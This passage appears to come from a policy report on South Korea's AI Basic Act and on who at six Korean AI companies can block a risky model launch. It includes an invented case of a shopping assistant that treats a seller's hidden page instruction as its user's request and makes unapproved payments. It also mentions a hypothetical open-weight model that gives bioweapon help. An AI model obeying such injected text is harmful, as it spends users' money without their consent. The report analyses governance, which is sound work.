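The principles these committees are supposed to apply are also voluntary. The government announced them on 24 August 2026, with three core values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven guidelines. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) thought they were more like a declaration of values than a set of rules. The government plans to add examples and checklists for particular industries. Until it does, a committee that wants to delay an email agent can probably make a stronger case with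 its own company's test results than by appealing to the common good.

### What counts as high-impact AI

High-impact AI, the category that Naver borrowed for ASF 2.0, covers only uses that could have serious effects in fields the Act lists. The fields include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, criminal investigations that use biometric data, hiring, lending, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add fields by decree.

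Under Article 33, the company first decides for itself whether its product is high-impact. It may ask the science minister to confirm the decision, and the minister may consult a committee of experts. A project team that decides its product is not high-impact avoids all the duties in Article 34, so a company would be wise to have someone outside the team check the decision.

The ministry has interpreted the category narrowly. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review article on how the ministry put the Act into practice, explains that the ministry's guideline largely excludes systems that leave the final decision to a person. The ministry noted that few current uses qualify apart from cars that can drive without human help.

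Suppose Naver Cloud sold banks a model that screens loan applicants. The model would probably be high-impact if it rejected people by itself, but probably not if a loan officer reviewed each recommendation. This distinction makes some sense because the officer can correct a mistake, but an officer who has to get through 200 recommendations a day may agree with nearly all of them, leaving applicants little better off than with the automatic system.

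Naver's personal agent, Samsung's writing assistant, SK Telecom's scam detector and KT's television agent do not obviously belong to any of the listed fields. LG AI Research's work on a system for reviewing new drugs comes closer, because it concerns health care and a public body uses it. But if officials make the final decision on each drug, the ministry may not count it either.

### What Article 34 asks of the organisation

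If the loan model did qualify, Naver Cloud would have to do five things:

- run a risk management plan;
- explain the model's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as is technically feasible;
- run a plan to protect users;
- put people in charge of managing and supervising the model;
- keep documents that show what it did.

The decree adds that the company must keep the documents for five years. The company must also publish the main points of its risk management, including how it organises the work, and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the AI. It can publish these on its website or at its offices, and may leave out trade secrets. Even so, Naver would have to publish more about the loan model than it now does about its risk management working group.

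The ministry describes what this organisation might look like in its guideline on operators' duties for high-impact AI. Existing staff can take on risk management alongside their other work, so a company need not create a new department. The ministry recommends that these staff be independent of the development department. Larger companies should also have an independent internal body evaluate the work or get outside verification. The ministry considers it ideal for companies that develop their own models to have a separate team check what the developers have built.

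These suggestions are sensible and would improve several of the six companies' arrangements. But the guideline is not legally binding, and "independent of the development department" does not necessarily mean independent of the executive who wants the launch.

The ministry's advice on human oversight is the closest it comes to addressing release authority. It says companies do not have to hire AI safety specialists for this task, but should clearly define who can intervene immediately when a system behaves abnormally, and on what criteria. At a bank, that person might step in if the loan model suddenly began to reject everyone from one district. But the advice concerns systems already in operation, so a company could follow it without deciding who can hold back a new one.

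Korean law gives privacy staff firmer support than AI risk staff. According to the guideline, the Personal Information Protection Act requires companies to let their privacy officer work independently. The ministry treats this as a useful model for AI risk staff but has not required companies to follow it. Cha Ho-beom oversees both privacy and AI governance at SK Telecom, so he can cite a statutory guarantee of independence in a dispute about privacy, but apparently not in one about the scam detector's accuracy.

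#### Open-weight models

A company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes that system's developer and takes on a developer's duties. For example, a start-up that downloaded K-EXAONE 2.0 and turned it into an automatic loan model would have to write the risk plan. The ministry advises such companies to look up the model's known weaknesses, test its answers with a red team and prepare to switch to another model.

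Putting this duty on the start-up is reasonable, since LG AI Research cannot know what everyone does with a downloaded model. But it also means Article 34 gives the institute little reason to withhold the weights. A flaw in the original model could reach dozens of high-impact systems, and each developer would have to find it separately.

#### Users and affected people

The Act defines users as those who receive an AI product or service. In the loan example, the bank is the user and the applicant is an "affected person". The user protection plan that Article 34 requires would therefore protect the bank, which has lawyers and can negotiate its own contract. Park considers this a basic mistake in the law and argues that the plan should protect the people the AI affects.

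The impact assessment in Article 35 is the only duty for high-impact AI meant for groups who have difficulty using AI. The company only has to "endeavor" to carry it out, but the assessment must consider these groups. In May 2026 the ministry published a draft amendment to the decree that would widen them to include job seekers and employees of small firms outside the capital region, according to Shin & Kim's Korean newsletter.

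Companies have a commercial reason to carry out the assessment. Government agencies that buy high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have gone through one, and the May draft included a procedure for identifying which products qualify. LG AI Research and SK Telecom both supply ministries, so their reviewers might persuade a sales manager more easily by citing government contracts than by citing basic rights. But Article 35 does not require a product to achieve a particular result, so a company could do the assessment, find a serious problem and still offer the product.

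### The three conditions of Article 32

Article 32 deals with the most powerful AI, usually called high-performance AI. It applies only if a system meets all three of these conditions, which the decree sets:

1. Its training used at least 10^26 computing operations in total.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. Its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

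The developer must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, including during development. It must also have a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and it must send the results to the science minister. The article does not require the minister's approval before launch or name a level of risk at which the company must withhold the system. Naver and Samsung promised in Seoul to set such a level for frontier AI.

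#### How far Korean models are from the threshold

A common estimate of training compute multiplies three numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words a model trains on. Active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time, so training them takes much less computation than their total size suggests.

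LG AI Research's K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters in total. If all of them were active, training would take about 1.4 trillion operations per token (6 × 236 billion), and reaching 10^26 operations would have required about 71 trillion tokens, an unusually large training set. Fewer parameters are actually active, so the model would have needed even more text.

The successor gives a more precise example, because its full name, K-EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B, includes the number of active parameters, 37 billion. If it trained on 30 trillion tokens, an assumption chosen only for illustration, the estimate would be:

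6 × 37 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6.7 × 10^24

That is about one-fifteenth of the threshold. The model would have needed about 450 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The formula leaves out some later stages of training, but these would have had to use about 14 times the compute of the main stage to make up the difference.

No Korean model is known to have crossed the threshold. Park wrote in about March 2026 that none had, and that outside estimates put only a few American models above it, including GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26 and Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26. K-EXAONE 2.0 and SK Telecom's A.X K2 came out later, but the calculation makes it very unlikely that K-EXAONE 2.0 crossed the threshold.

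The 500-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA X that Naver was developing in 2026 could reach the threshold for Article 32, depending on how it is trained. If the model used every parameter for each token, it would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion training tokens. If it used only a tenth of its parameters, it would need ten times as many tokens. A model of the same advertised size could therefore fall under Article 32 or stay far below the threshold.

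### Guidelines and a draft notice

On the day the Act took effect, the ministry also published guidelines on the safety duties in Article 32. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* (2026), they cover how to determine whether the duties apply and which entity is responsible, how to assess foreseeable risks, and how to keep monitoring a system. They also cover escalating incidents inside the company and reporting them to outsiders. The guidelines are a reference for companies and create no new duties.

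The ministry's guidelines usefully cover internal escalation, which is one of the main weaknesses of the bodies at Naver and Samsung. But the guidelines deal with escalation after an incident, and a reviewer who objects to a launch needs a way to escalate the objection before anything goes wrong.

The ministry then drafted a binding notice with more precise rules. It was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA, a US-based software industry association, commented on it in *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The deadlines below are therefore proposals.

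Under the draft, a safety incident occurs when a malfunction or similar cause actually harms someone's life, body or basic rights, or seriously harms public safety. The developer would have to send three reports. Suppose it learned of an incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March and used all the time it had for the first report:

| Report | Deadline in the draft | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The incident has occurred | 24 hours after the company becomes aware of it | 2 March, 9 a.m. |
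| First response | 7 days after the first report | 9 March |
| Results | 15 days after the first report | 17 March |

The final report would have to explain the cause, the extent of the harm, what the company did about any remaining risk, and how it would prevent a recurrence.

The 24-hour deadline would probably change a company's organisation more than anything in Article 28. A committee that meets once a month, like Kakao's Enterprise Risk Management Committee, could not decide in time whether an event counted as an incident. The company would need someone on duty with the authority to make that decision and to get information from engineers at once. That person would also be an obvious choice to switch off a faulty system, although the draft's reporting rules do not require the company to grant that power.

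#### The software industry's objections

BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice because the ministry had begun reviewing the whole Act in March 2026 and might soon change rules that companies had prepared for. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which are more likely than the Korean companies to develop a covered model.

One of BSA's objections concerns companies that modify a model. The draft counts all computing related to training toward the threshold, including fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. A company whose "substantial modification" took a model past the threshold would take on every duty in Article 32. It would then have to assess risks from the original training without access to the original data or test results. BSA proposes limiting the modifying company's responsibility to the risks its own changes create. The objection is fair,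 but under this proposal nobody would have to assess the combined system if the original model was below the threshold, because its developer would have no duties under Article 32. The ministry could address this by requiring the original developer to share its test results.

BSA also considers the deadlines too short. It says the European Union generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while California requires a report within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Finding the cause of a complicated failure in 15 days may be impossible, but the ministry could accept a provisional explanation and a later correction. The 24-hour report is easier to defend because the company only has to report that something happened.

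The weakest request is that the reporting duty should begin only once a company has confirmed an incident. Companies need time to rule out false alarms, but under this rule a slow investigation could delay the report. A better compromise would be for the duty to begin when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

### Penalties and the grace period

The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, for certain violations, such as failing to tell users that a product runs on generative AI. Samsung's operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 averaged about that much every four seconds. The ministry can also order a company to stop or correct a violation.

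An order to stop could matter much more than the fine. If Naver Cloud offered the automatic loan model without a risk plan, the ministry could presumably order it to stop until it had one. This power differs from release authority because the ministry would act on a violation of the Act. A company that had written all its plans and records could launch a poor product without giving the ministry an obvious reason to intervene.

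The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines, which runs until 22 January 2027 or later. During this period it investigates only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. It also runs a help desk for companies.

The grace period on fines gives companies time to learn complicated rules, and it probably helps small firms most. Park cites a survey that found start-ups knew little about the Act and had done little to prepare for it. But the grace period also means that a compliance officer at a large company can't warn of an immediate fine. A product manager who wants to launch in December can reply that a missing document will not lead to a fine before late January.

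### What the Act leaves to directors

The Act imposes no general duty on boards to set up an AI committee, approve AI releases or receive reports on AI safety. Naver, Samsung and other Korean developers can decide how much to involve their directors.

Directors of Korean companies have general duties of care and loyalty under the Commercial Act. Directors who ignored a written warning from testers that a product was likely to injure people could face difficult questions about whether they had acted with proper care. This gives directors a reason to ask about serious risks and a safety office a reason to put its warnings in writing.

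But these duties are a poor substitute for a release procedure because they do not determine who must approve a model or which test results the board must see. A director who never heard about the misdirected emails would also be in a better position than one who read the report and did nothing, at least if the company had a reasonable system for passing on bad news. The Act could have helped by requiring companies to report certain risks to the board. Instead, it places its duties on the "operator" and lets each company decide who carries them out.

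### The dispute over the law's reach

Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported that when the ministry published the draft decree, civil society groups complained that the Act covered almost nothing and called the regulation "virtually non-existent". Industry representatives said it demanded too much and would make Korean AI less competitive.

Four organisations have led the civil society campaign, among them the lawyers' group Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They wanted Korea to prohibit some uses of AI, as the European Union does, but the Act contains no such prohibitions. The National Human Rights Commission, a public body, took a similar position, asking the ministry to strengthen the draft decree and opposing a delay to the Act. One lawmaker had proposed a bill to delay the Act by three years, but it failed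 to win enough support in committee.

Industry groups have focused on unclear duties. CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, asked for more precise definitions and criticised the process for deciding which AI is high-impact. In December 2025 BSA called on the ministry to suspend Articles 31 to 36 and to get a court's permission before inspecting a company's premises. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the American think tank ITIF proposed leaving the rules for medical, financial and transport AI to the ministries that know those fields.

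Park shares some of the concerns on each side. Park argues that the ministry reduced the burden on companies by narrowing the law through guidelines instead of amending it, but overlooked the people AI affects. Park led the group whose draft became the prototype for a government plan to amend the Act, so Park has a stake in the debate. The criticism is still convincing because anyone can check it against the wording of Articles 34 and 35.

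Both complaints can be true, since a developer can waste weeks working out whether its loan model is high-impact and a rejected applicant can still end up with no protection. On release decisions, though, the civil society groups have the better case. Most of the disputed products at the six companies fall outside the Act's strictest duties, and even the products subject to those duties do not have to pass any particular safety test.

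The ministry's review could change this. Its working group, launched in March 2026, includes academics, companies and civil society organisations. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether training compute is still a good criterion, whether Article 32 should apply to models or whole systems, and who should bear the duties. Settling all three questions would still leave a company free to decide who can block a launch. A modest addition would require companies to name, for each high-impact or high-performance system, the person who approved its release and any reviewer who objected.

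### What the companies changed

Four of the six companies have linked changes in their reviews to the Act: Naver in how it classifies services, LG AI Research in its plan for a stricter assessment, SK Telecom in its portal and staff training, and Kakao in the questions it put to its outside advisers. There is no equally clear example for Samsung or KT.

None of the four companies has said that the Act led it to give a reviewer the power to hold a release. This is unsurprising, since the Act requires plans and records, but the companies may have made other changes without announcing them.

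Some company rules go further than the law. ASF 2.0 requires an impact assessment for the riskiest services in the fields the Act lists, while Article 35 only encourages one. KT's rule on postponing high-risk releases has no equivalent in the Act, and KT published it two months before the National Assembly passed the law.

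## One failed safety test followed through six companies

Suppose that on 7 December 2026 testers find a serious fault in a consumer assistant due to launch on 14 December. The assistant compares prices and can pay with a stored card. If a seller hides an instruction in the text of a product page, the assistant sometimes mistakes it for a request from its user and buys something the user never approved. The trick worked in six of 200 tests, or 3 percent. The product team wants to launch on time and fix the fault by 14 January.

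The case and its numbers are invented. All six companies get the same assistant here, so that only their published rules differ.

The losses from a month with the fault would depend on how fast criminals learn of the trick, which nobody can measure before launch. Suppose a million people use the assistant in that time, the average payment is 50,000 won, and the assistant makes an unapproved payment on 3 percent of rigged pages, as in the test. If one user in 1,000 comes across a rigged page, that makes 30 unapproved payments worth 1.5 million won, which any of these companies could easily refund. If word spreads among criminals and one user in 20 comes across a rigged page, there are 1,500 such payments, worth 75 million won. The testers and the product team could therefore honestly disagree about the same result.

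The company could also launch on 14 December with payments switched off. Reviewers who can require a fix might secure this change even if they cannot delay the launch.

### Who could stop the launch on 14 December

The product team would probably have the most trouble at KT. KT's 2024 rule postpones high-risk releases, but the company also wrote that it would release a low-risk system and keep monitoring it, so the team would argue that a few refundable payments are a low risk. In July 2026, KT named consent, meaning the scope of what a user has authorised, as a core element of trust in AI agents, according to The Asia Business Daily. The testers could answer that an assistant that spends money without approval lacks that consent.

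The executives on KT's Deployment Safety Board would decide. Bae Soon-min, who then led KT's review, told GSMA that the board's reviews had led teams to consider the effects of AI early instead of "seeking post-hoc approval". Launching in December and repairing in January would be close to the post-hoc approval that Bae said teams had stopped seeking. KT has since reorganised, however, so the testers might first have to find out who now does the board's job.

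Kakao's executives also have to approve a model before its release, after the Enterprise Risk Management Committee agrees with the safety assessment. The committee's regular December meeting falls on the 31st, 17 days after the planned launch, so the product team would have to ask for a special meeting or try to bypass the committee. Kakao promises in one of its AI principles to manage its AI strictly so that external factors do not affect it. A rigged product page is such a factor, so the testers could cite this principle. The executives could still approve the launch after reading all this.

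The answer might be clearer if one of the group's financial companies, such as KakaoBank, had built the assistant. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a Korean regime, introduced in 2024, under which financial companies divide responsibility for risk management and internal control among their executives, with the board's approval. That division may have to cover AI risks. The bank's testers could then find out which executive was responsible for the fault, though this would not give them the power to stop the launch.

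At Naver, the testers could make a good case from the text of ASF 2.0. NAVER undertakes to prevent economic harm "whether caused by the AI service itself or by external factors", which includes harm started by a dishonest seller. Naver also requires suitable safety measures in advance for a widely used service with a notable risk, and a repair in January would come too late to meet that requirement. The product team could reply that it had added a smaller measure, such as a limit of 30,000 won per payment, and the AI Safety Center would then have to argue that the limit was not enough.

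If the team refused to do more, the Center would have to escalate the dispute, and the launch date could pass in the meantime. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, presented the framework in July. Lee reported the talk in some detail but did not mention anyone who could stop a launch.

The product team's plan would fit the procedures at SK Telecom and LG AI Research. SK Telecom's portal would show the January repair as work in progress, though the red team has the power to require improvements and could use it to insist on switching off payments. At LG AI Research, the product team could give the payment fault the highest priority, P0, set the repair deadline for 14 January and still launch in December.

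Samsung has its evaluators plan a second assessment to check that developers have dealt with a fault "promptly and effectively". A response that took a month might count as prompt, and the launch would not have to wait for it.

Samsung's testers might do better by treating the fault as a quality problem. Employees can report such problems through the Quality Management Advocate system, and quality staff must report safety issues to management immediately. If the assistant came with a new phone, Samsung's stricter rules for hardware could delay the phone. That would give the testers strong leverage, because managers would probably rather remove the payment function than accept a delay. This approach looks much less promising if Samsung adds the assistant to phones that people already own.

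| Company | Who hears first | Who can demand a fix | Who can hold the launch | Who settles a dispute | Grade of the safety staff | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Service team, with the AI Safety Center | Probably the AI Safety Center | Nobody named | Board or its risk management committee | Advising, perhaps requiring a fix | How a dispute reaches the board, and whether the launch waits |
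| Samsung | Evaluators and developers | Evaluators, but developers choose the fix | Nobody named in the AI rules | Probably the AI Strategy Committee under a chief executive | Requiring a fix | Whether the second assessment comes before launch |
| Kakao | AI Safety | AI Safety | Executives | Executives | Requiring a fix, and in effect holding the release during tests | Whether executives see every case |
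| LG AI Research | Project team | The impact assessment obliges the team to choose one | Nobody named | AI Ethics Committee | Requiring a fix, by a date the team can move | Whether a P0 item stops a release |
| SK Telecom | Business team, then the AI Governance Team and red team | Red team | Nobody named | Not stated | Requiring a fix | Whether the red team checks the fix before launch |
| KT | The product's responsible-AI officer | Deployment Safety Board | Deployment Safety Board | Deployment Safety Board | Advising | Whether one objection is enough, and whether the board still meets |

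Kakao and KT have the firmest rules because their products need an approval that takes safety into account. At the other four, a senior manager presumably also approves any big launch, but may do so for business reasons without having to look at the test result. If the safety staff at those companies are slow or hesitant, the assistant launches on 14 December.

Under Kakao's and KT's rules, executives still decide whether to launch. None of the six companies' published rules let a safety specialist refuse the launch outright.

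### When a fix comes too late

Now suppose the system is an open-weight model, and the testers find that it gives serious help with a biological weapon. It can guide a person with modest training through a step that amateurs usually fail. The team wants to publish the model on 14 December and replace it with a safer version in January.

A safer replacement would reach only the people who chose to download it. One copy of the original would be enough for someone intending harm, and a skilled user could also retrain it to remove its safeguards. If people downloaded the model as fast as they did LG AI Research's EXAONE 4.0, it would be downloaded about a million times before the replacement appeared. LG AI Research says total downloads of its EXAONE models had passed 8.8 million by December 2025.

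KT's answer becomes firmer. Its 2024 rule covers models as well as services, and here both the risk and the potential for misuse are clearly high. The team could no longer propose to release first and monitor afterwards, because KT cannot monitor a copy on someone else's computer.

At Naver, the answer depends on which framework applies. ASF Beta, the 2024 framework, tells staff to withhold such a system or not to deploy it at all. It also says to deploy a system only if its safeguards "have proven effective", which is hard to show when users can remove them. Restricting access to authorised users, one of ASF Beta's milder options, would not work, because Naver could check the qualifications of the first person to download the weights but not those of anyone that person shared them with.

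Naver wrote ASF 2.0 for services, so it fits a downloadable file poorly. The AI Safety Center does cover models, so it would probably hear of the finding. But if ASF Beta has lapsed, the Center would have no published rule that lets it stop the release.

The promise that Naver and Samsung made in Seoul could also apply here, since it concerns severe risks. But a fairly small model trained on specialised biological data might give dangerous help without counting as frontier AI, and the two companies could then argue that they never promised to withhold it. Samsung tests for dangerous information, so its staff might well find the problem, but its published rules still name nobody who could withhold the model.

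The same people at Kakao would decide, but they would lose their easiest compromise, which for the payment assistant was to approve the launch on condition that the team fixed it within a month. Once weights are published, a fix protects only those who install the new version. LG AI Research often moves unfinished measures to a later project, and it would lose that option for the same reason. Its Ethics Committee would surely want to discuss a finding about weapons, but no published rule requires the release to wait for that discussion.

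The most worrying change is at SK Telecom. If its portal covers only services, the people who could demand a fix to the assistant might have no formal role in releasing the model.

A rule that ties a test result to a decision would help most in this case. 장 and colleagues describe one in OpenAI's December 2023 framework. OpenAI rated four kinds of risk, one of which included chemical and biological weapons, and could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower. If testers gave a model a higher rating, the product head would have to show that the rating was wrong, and the testers would not have to argue that the danger outweighed the launch. The company still writes the scale and can change it, but changing a published scale a week before a launch would be embarrassing.

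Large companies seem to accept that this is the developer's job. 장 and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Accenture and Stanford University in which 88 percent of more than 1,000 organisations agreed that foundation model developers are responsible for reducing the associated risks. When a model's weights are released openly, only the developer can act before the model spreads.

### What a board's final word is worth

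Naver's directors have the final word on AI safety matters, so testers who fail to persuade the product team could still persuade the board. This gives the testers real power over releases only if their concern reaches the board, the directors understand it and meet in time, and the launch waits for their answer.

All four conditions have to hold together, which is harder than it sounds. If each held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, the chance that all four held would be:

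0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The conditions are probably linked. A company that informs its directors promptly is also more likely to wait for them, so 41 percent may be too low. But if one condition never holds, it doesn't matter how reliable the other three are.

#### Reaching the board

A report of the payment fault would have to go through several managers to reach Naver's directors. Each manager could reasonably think a refundable payment was too minor to pass on, so the concern might never reach the directors even if nobody hid anything.

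The best reply is that very bad news tends to reach the directors. An executive who kept a weapon finding from them would be risking a career, and the directors' legal duty of care gives them a reason to ask about such findings. This is fairly convincing for the weapon finding but much less so for the payments fault, because the managers would disagree with the testers about how serious that fault was.

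A bad result might also reach the directors through outside testers. In a January 2025 interview reported in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Research Institute said it planned to evaluate AI systems but keep the results confidential. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to cooperate, and it is sensible for a finding about weapons. But shareholders and journalists would not know to ask the directors about a bad result, and if managers kept it to themselves, the directors might never hear of it.

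#### Understanding the concern

Directors may have little experience of AI. Samsung's *Board Committees* lists six committees, covering management, audit, the nomination of independent directors, related-party transactions, pay and sustainability. None is devoted to AI or technology risk. A director who heard that an attack worked 3 percent of the time might think the assistant was 97 percent safe, without realising that a criminal can try it on every user who visits a page.

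But directors regularly decide on products they could not build themselves. A former judge or banker can ask who would lose money, how quickly the company could switch off payments and why the repair will take until January. The answers would be enough to make a good decision about the assistant.

Directors would struggle to judge the weapon result. Few people can tell whether a model's advice adds much to what is already in textbooks, and the company would have good reason to leave the details out of the board's papers. The board could ask an outside expert, as Naver promises to do for key decisions. It could be hard to find someone qualified, independent and available that week, so the company would need to have an expert on call.

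#### Meeting in time

A week is usually long enough to hold a board meeting if someone requests one. Samsung's sustainability committee can meet on 24 hours' notice. When a committee approves an item, Samsung immediately notifies all its directors, any of whom may then call for a board meeting. A company that can arrange a meeting about an acquisition at short notice can also arrange one about an AI model.

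However, the notification starts with a committee's decision, and nobody would routinely put a new assistant on a committee's agenda, so the directors would have nothing to react to. This condition therefore depends less on timing than on whether the testers, or someone willing to speak for them, can ask for a meeting.

#### Making the launch wait

Naver has not published a rule that a launch must wait while the board considers a concern. A defender of the arrangement could say Naver doesn't need one, because no sensible product head would launch a service two days before the directors ruled on it. If one did, the directors could order the team to withdraw it.

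That answer works for the assistant, because if the directors met on 16 December and objected, Naver could switch off payments the same afternoon and refund the few customers who had lost money. It doesn't work for the open-weight model, because the directors would meet two days too late to stop its release.

The argument about the board therefore fails as it stands, mainly because of this last condition. It would be much stronger if the testers could hold the launch until the directors replied. The product team would then need the meeting more than the testers did, so it would have every reason to get the matter onto the agenda, explain it clearly and find a date that week. The team would also present the facts in its own favour, so the testers should be able to send the directors their own one-page account.

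### Faults that should never reach the directors

Most consumer risks do not need a board, and that is the best objection to all this. A large company may add dozens of AI features in a year, and its board would do a bad job of ruling on every misdirected payment or rude reply. The payment fault needs somebody who knows the product and can decide by Wednesday to launch without payments.

But the objection also weakens the case for relying on the board's final word. If the directors should not hear of ordinary faults, their authority cannot help the testers with those faults, so the testers need some authority of their own, lower in the company. For the assistant, the power to hold a launch for a few days would be enough, and the hold could lapse unless a senior executive extended it. Testers might use this power too often, but losing a week matters little for a product that will run for years.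 For the weights, a hold should last until the directors have decided, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, would be permanent.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause might reduce the need for such powers. In *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스*, an article on how to regulate AI safety, Kim Yun-myung (2024) writes that policy has so far relied on voluntary efforts by companies based on AI ethics, while the European Union is moving towards regulation. Kim thinks that liability without fault and a shift in the burden of proof could make AI safer in practice.

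Both would help with the assistant. A customer who lost 50,000 won would not have to prove the company had been careless. When arguing for launching on time, the product head would have to count 75 million won in possible losses and the cost of handling 1,500 complaints. That might settle the dispute without anyone using a formal power, or the company might decide the launch was still worth it and pay the customers back.

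Liability would do much less to prevent harm from the weapon. The damage could exceed everything the company owned, and the victims might never learn which model the attacker had used. Kim Yun-myung also calls for continuous monitoring by civil society. Consumer groups would soon hear about unapproved payments, because customers check their card statements, but they would probably not hear about the weapon finding until after the release, if at all. The decision to delay the release would therefore have to come from inside the company.
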